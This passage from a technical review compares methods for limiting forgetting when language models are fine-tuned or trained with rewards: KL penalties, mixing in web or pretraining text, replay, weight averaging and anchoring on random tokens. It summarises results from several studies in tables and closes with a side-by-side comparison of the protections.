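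Even this light training lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 15.4 points. The 14-billion-parameter model lost the most, 20.9 points, and ended up below the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. The trend with model size was the opposite in the unpenalized chat runs described earlier.

Riemer and colleagues then added passages of open web text, a KL penalty toward the starting model, or both. The table averages the results over the four models. The gain on the new task is the increase, from about 81, in a score for similarity to reference answers.

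| Web passages per training example | β | Fall on general benchmarks | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Mixing in web text alone removed about two thirds of the forgetting without reducing the gain on the new task by much. Adding a weak penalty roughly halved the remaining forgetting. With three passages per example and β = 0.001, the models learned the new task at least as well as with ordinary tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. A stronger penalty eliminated forgetting but also reduced learning.

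The main drawback is the extra computing time. Adding one web passage per example doubles the computation, and adding three quadruples it. Seven passages were no better than three. The KL penalty adds little memory use with LoRA, because switching the adapter off gives the starting model, so the computer doesn't need to hold a second copy.

The strong result for the penalty alone seems to conflict with InstructGPT, where even a large KL coefficient couldn't restore the lost scores. Both studies applied the penalty only to prompts from the new training. Their coefficients aren't comparable, because InstructGPT's penalty is weighed against a learned reward and the other study's against a next-token loss. The results probably differ because the training damaged the models in different ways. A thousand short examples may have taught the models a general habit, such as answering briefly, that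 also appeared on the new task's prompts, where a penalty could counter it. If the change mostly affects other kinds of prompts, a penalty on the training prompts has less to correct. Neither study tested this explanation.

Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text that the model had generated itself, which would remove the need for outside data, but they couldn't make the text varied enough to make a meaningful difference. Drayson used self-generated text to tune a 120-billion-parameter model, with prompts from a public collection of chats to steer what the model wrote. This gives more control over the content, and it also means that a person has chosen which skills the text covers.

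### The reach of the added data

Mixing and replay protect only the skills that someone thought to include. General web text comes closest to an exception because it contains skills that nobody has listed, but it has few examples of the rare ones. InstructGPT's training included about 2 million pretraining passages, so a language that made up one passage in 100,000 would have appeared about 20 times. Web text is also a poor match for skills that a model learned after pretraining, such as calling tools in the right format or refusing a dangerous request.

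Data for a particular skill protects it more strongly, but only if a developer knows that the skill is at risk. Phan and colleagues' mix repaired the ability to pick out objects because it contained examples of locating them. Replaying examples from the current run protects the narrowest range of skills, since the stored examples cover only the run's own prompts. To protect French during a run on mathematics, a developer has to add French examples, and a test that includes no French won't show that they are needed.

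## Averaging weights, and how the protections compare

KL penalties, data mixing and replay all need a set of prompts or texts, but weight averaging does not. A developer takes the parameters θ₀ of the model before reward optimization and the parameters θ of the model after it, and computes

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

separately for each parameter. An α of 0 gives back the starting model and an α of 1 gives the trained one. The calculation happens after training, so it requires no old data and no further updates, although choosing a good α does require some tests.

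### What moving part of the way back does

For small parameter changes, the KL on any set of prompts grows with the square of the change. Averaging multiplies the change by α, so it multiplies the KL by α². At α = 0.5, the KL should therefore fall to about a quarter of its original value on every kind of prompt, including mathematics, French and any kind that nobody thought to list.

Averaging also reduces the gain on the new task, but it may reduce the damage to old tasks by more. Suppose each task's loss grows with the square of the distance from its best weights, θ₀ for an old task and θ for the new one. Halfway between θ₀ and θ, the model has a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the gain.

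This reasoning can fail when the two models' weights are far apart. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b. The settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both return the input unchanged. Their average, a = b = 0, always returns zero, so averaging destroys an ability both networks had.

### Averaging against its rivals in 2023

Lin and colleagues made the widest direct comparison of these methods. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat transcripts, then ran the reward training described earlier. In each round, they generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts and trained the model on the best response to each prompt. They tested common sense with three question-answering benchmarks, reading with SQuAD and DROP, and French-to-English translation.

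They compared averaging with the following methods:

- stopping training early
- penalizing changes in the parameters
- LoRA
- distillation, which here penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities
- a moving average of the parameters during training

Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. At a given reward, averaging weights kept more of the old skills than nearly all the other methods.

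For most of the rival methods, the researchers collected the best responses from an unprotected run and retrained the starting model on them with the protection added, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how those protections would work in live training.

They tested KL penalties separately, using PPO with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. Smaller coefficients were impractical because PPO collapsed before reaching its best reward.

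The researchers also tried replaying OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, in amounts from a quarter to four times the size of the alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension and worse on common sense and translation. They attribute this to the size of the pretraining set. They say even the largest replay sample covered only about 0.03% of it, so some abilities may have had few examples. Their token counts give 0.13% (four times 400 million tokens, out of 1.2 trillion). Either share is tiny, but the number of examples of each ability probably matters more.

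### Averaging some layers more than others

To explain why averaging works, Lin and colleagues analyze a simple classifier that relies on n features, each of which fails with probability p. Its accuracy rises with (1 − p)√n. If two classifiers for the same task share n_o of their features, the accuracy of their average rises with

(1 − p) × √2 × n / √(n + n_o)

If the two models share no features, this equals (1 − p)√(2n), the same as for one classifier with twice as many features. If they share all their features, averaging adds nothing. For two unrelated tasks, one model's features don't help with the other's task.

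The researchers reasoned that chat and translation have most in common in a network's early layers, which represent things like word meanings. When they averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the old skills improved. Averaging had the same effect after DPO and PPO. These results support the explanation, although a language model is far more complicated than the classifier in the proof.

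They then gave the early, middle and late layers their own values of α. With the average of the three held fixed, the method chooses the values that make the averaged model most likely to produce the trained model's high-reward responses, so it needs no data for the old skills. This worked better than ordinary averaging for several training methods. Dividing the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably because the extra values overfitted the reward.

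The layer-wise version slightly improved Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, in chat, reading and translation, without making any of the three worse. Its win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2.

The researchers recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting alignment. By their formula, that would keep only a fifth of the change made in training, which is hard to reconcile with no loss of reward. α may instead be the starting model's share in those experiments, so a developer should test several values before adopting 0.2.

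### Why OpenAI's results favour data mixing

OpenAI found that mixing in pretraining text preserved InstructGPT's benchmark scores better than a stronger KL penalty did. Lin and colleagues found that replaying such text usually did worse than averaging weights. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's published comparison didn't include averaging.

The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining difference. In its sweeps, OpenAI tracked SQuADv2 and DROP, both tests of reading comprehension, the one area where replay beat averaging in the later study. If OpenAI had tuned its mixture on translation or common sense, mixing might have looked less effective.

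OpenAI also probably used a higher proportion of pretraining text than the later study. OpenAI used eight pretraining passages for every response, and pretraining passages are usually longer than chat responses. The later study used at most four tokens of pretraining data for each token of alignment data.

The two studies also differed in algorithm (PPO versus repeated fine-tuning on the best responses) and in model size (up to 175 billion parameters versus 3 billion). Neither study varied these factors separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

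### Averaging after supervised fine-tuning

*Model Merging (2026)* describes averaging weights with the base model as a common but less systematically studied way to recover general skills, for example after tuning for robotics. Recent tests show that it doesn't always work.

Thede and colleagues averaged the weights of models tuned on legal data with the same models' weights before tuning. They mainly used TIES, a variant that discards most of the smaller parameter changes before merging. Giving more weight to the original model reduced forgetting but also reduced the gains on legal tasks. This trade-off remained with plain averaging, with other merging rules, and when they merged after DPO. Applying DPO to an already merged model recovered some of the lost legal performance. They did not test merging on their GRPO models. LoRA showed the same trade-off, with smaller adapters forgetting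 less but also learning less.

These results are compatible with the earlier comparison, because averaging can give a better trade-off than the other methods and still lose some of the new skill.

Thede and colleagues also replaced their legal training mixture with the same amount of general instruction data. Robustness to reworded prompts and adherence to output formats improved, but mathematics, reasoning and refusal of unsafe requests got worse. Removing the general half of the legal mixture had similarly uneven effects. These results look less encouraging than those of Riemer and colleagues, in which web text removed about two thirds of the forgetting, possibly because general instruction data still trains a model to imitate answers unlike its own, whatever their subject.

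Averaging can even make a tuned model worse. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) merged a programming model and two reasoning models with the models they came from, then counted the questions that changed from right to wrong. Mixing in even a small share of the earlier weights lowered the performance of the programming model and severely lowered that of one reasoning model. The other reasoning model improved slightly overall but also lost some correct answers. The researchers suspect that training had moved the weights too far for averaging to work, but they didn't test this. None of the three models had gone through reinforcement learning.

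If the distance between the two models is the problem, merging them more often might help. *ORBIT (2026)* describes a method that merges them during fine-tuning, at times determined by that distance, instead of once at the end.

### Averaging after reinforcement learning

Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B by reinforcement learning to find routes through grids, and compared several protections, including averaging, on ten other benchmarks. The table shows route-finding accuracy and the largest fall on any of the ten, as a percentage of the original score.

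| Training | Route-finding accuracy | Largest fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | none |
| GSPO | 78.7% | 27.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 75.7% | 33.2% |
| GSPO with a penalty on changing important parameters | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| GSPO, averaged with α = 0.5 | 55.3% | 34.4% |
| GSPO, averaged with α = 0.6 | 71.5% | 10.1% |
| GSPO anchored on real data | 85.7% | 14.1% |
| GSPO anchored on random tokens | 87.0% | 3.5% |

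With α = 0.6, averaging cut the worst loss by almost two thirds and lowered route-finding accuracy by 7 points. But accuracy on this new skill did not rise steadily with α. It was only 20% at α = 0.4, and it was lower at 0.9 than at 0.6.

As in the tiny network, averaging weights at α = 0.5 damaged a skill that both models had. On RealWorldQA, which asks questions about everyday photographs, the original model scored 58.4% and the GSPO model 59.2%, but the averaged model scored 38.3%. The failure did not appear at α = 0.6, so a developer who tested only one of these values would have misjudged the method. The experiment covers one model and one task, so it can't show how common such failures are.

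The last two rows use a penalty that Kumar and colleagues developed. The anchors are fixed inputs on which the model must keep behaving as it did before training. At each position in an anchor, the method averages the vectors for all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and penalizes the squared distance between this average and the starting model's. The penalty gives more weight to positions where the starting model had a few plausible next tokens.

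Surprisingly, the anchors can be random tokens. The researchers used 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Real data worked better with 320 sequences, but random tokens did as well with 640. Across three training tasks and three model sizes, the largest fall on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. With the KL penalty on the training prompts instead, one run fell 36% on a benchmark.

Random anchors can protect skills that nobody thought to include in the anchor data. On six further benchmarks, the largest fall was 7.4% with random anchors and 29.9% with real ones. The real anchors preserved text reading, which their data covered, but not the interpretation of diagrams, which was missing from it. According to the theory behind the method, protecting skills that closely resemble the new task still requires relevant data. The evidence comes mostly from vision-language models. Four text-only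 models forgot less even without the method, so it had less forgetting to prevent.

### Effects on calibration, diversity and safety

The best evidence of how averaging affects more than task scores is in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025). Hu, Minixhofer and Collier averaged the weights of released base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. They mostly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but straight-line averaging gave nearly the same results. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B, where α is the instruction-tuned model's share. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and a higher ToxiGen score means safer output.

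| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instruction following (IFEval) | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% | 52.9% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

The halfway model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and had half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned one, but it followed instructions far less reliably. At α = 0.9, the model kept almost all of its ability to follow instructions and do mathematics, and its calibration still improved somewhat.

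Even this small step sharply reduced safety. The ToxiGen score fell from 86.4 to 58.2 at α = 0.9. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3. Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because the base model is already public, but that does little to help a company that wants its own chatbot to remain safe. Averaging suits some skills better than others because it weakens everything training added, including behaviour the developer wants to keep.

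The calibration results are also limited because adjusting the temperature can lower ECE too. Hu and colleagues point out that this adjustment can't raise accuracy, whereas averaging did. But they don't report AUROC, so the merged models' confidence may be no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Averaging also recovered some variety. On a test of open-ended prompts, some Gemma-3-12B merges gave useful answers that contained more distinct ideas than the instruction-tuned model's. On a test of predicting how groups of people respond to surveys and experiments, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one. Averaging partly reverses all of post-training at once, so these experiments don't show how much of the lost calibration or variety came from reward optimization.

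### The protections side by side

The table brings together these results and those for KL penalties, mixing and replay. "Not measured" means the studies behind that row did not isolate the effect.

| Protection | What it needs | What it can protect | Effect on task skills | Diversity | Calibration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the training prompts | A reference model | Behaviour on those prompts, and other behaviour indirectly | Partial protection; strong penalties slow learning | Keeps the ratio of equally rewarded answers in theory, but common settings allow collapse | Not measured | 37% more time per step in Kumar and colleagues' tests |
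| KL penalty on prompts for an old skill | Those prompts and a reference model | The skill they call for | Large gains in retained mathematics during chat training | CoKL aims to keep the mix of correct answers | Not measured | First step took 323 seconds instead of 205 for the smallest CoKL model |
| Mixing in pretraining or web text | Suitable text | Skills common in the text | Recovered much of InstructGPT's loss; less reliable for rare skills | Not measured | Not measured | About twice the training time for InstructGPT |
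| Replaying a run's own successes | Stored correct answers | Problems in the current run | Less forgetting within the run, often with higher final accuracy | Higher pass@64 than GRPO alone | Not measured | Storage and extra training on old answers |
| LoRA or early stopping | No extra data | Any skill, by limiting the total change | Less forgetting, but less learning | Not measured | Not measured | No more than ordinary training |
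| Weight averaging | The weights before and after training | Any skill, if the two models are close enough | Best overall trade-off for Lin and colleagues, but unreliable in later tests | More distinct ideas in Hu and colleagues' test | Lower ECE; ranking not measured | No training, but several values of α to test |
| Anchoring on random tokens | The starting model's outputs on those tokens | Skills nobody listed, except those very close to the new task | Worst loss of 9.1% across nine combinations of task and model size | Not measured | Not measured | 11% more time per step |

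The costs come from different models and baselines, so they can be compared only roughly. The calibration column has the largest gap in evidence, since averaging is the only protection in the table with a direct result there, and that result covers all of post-training.
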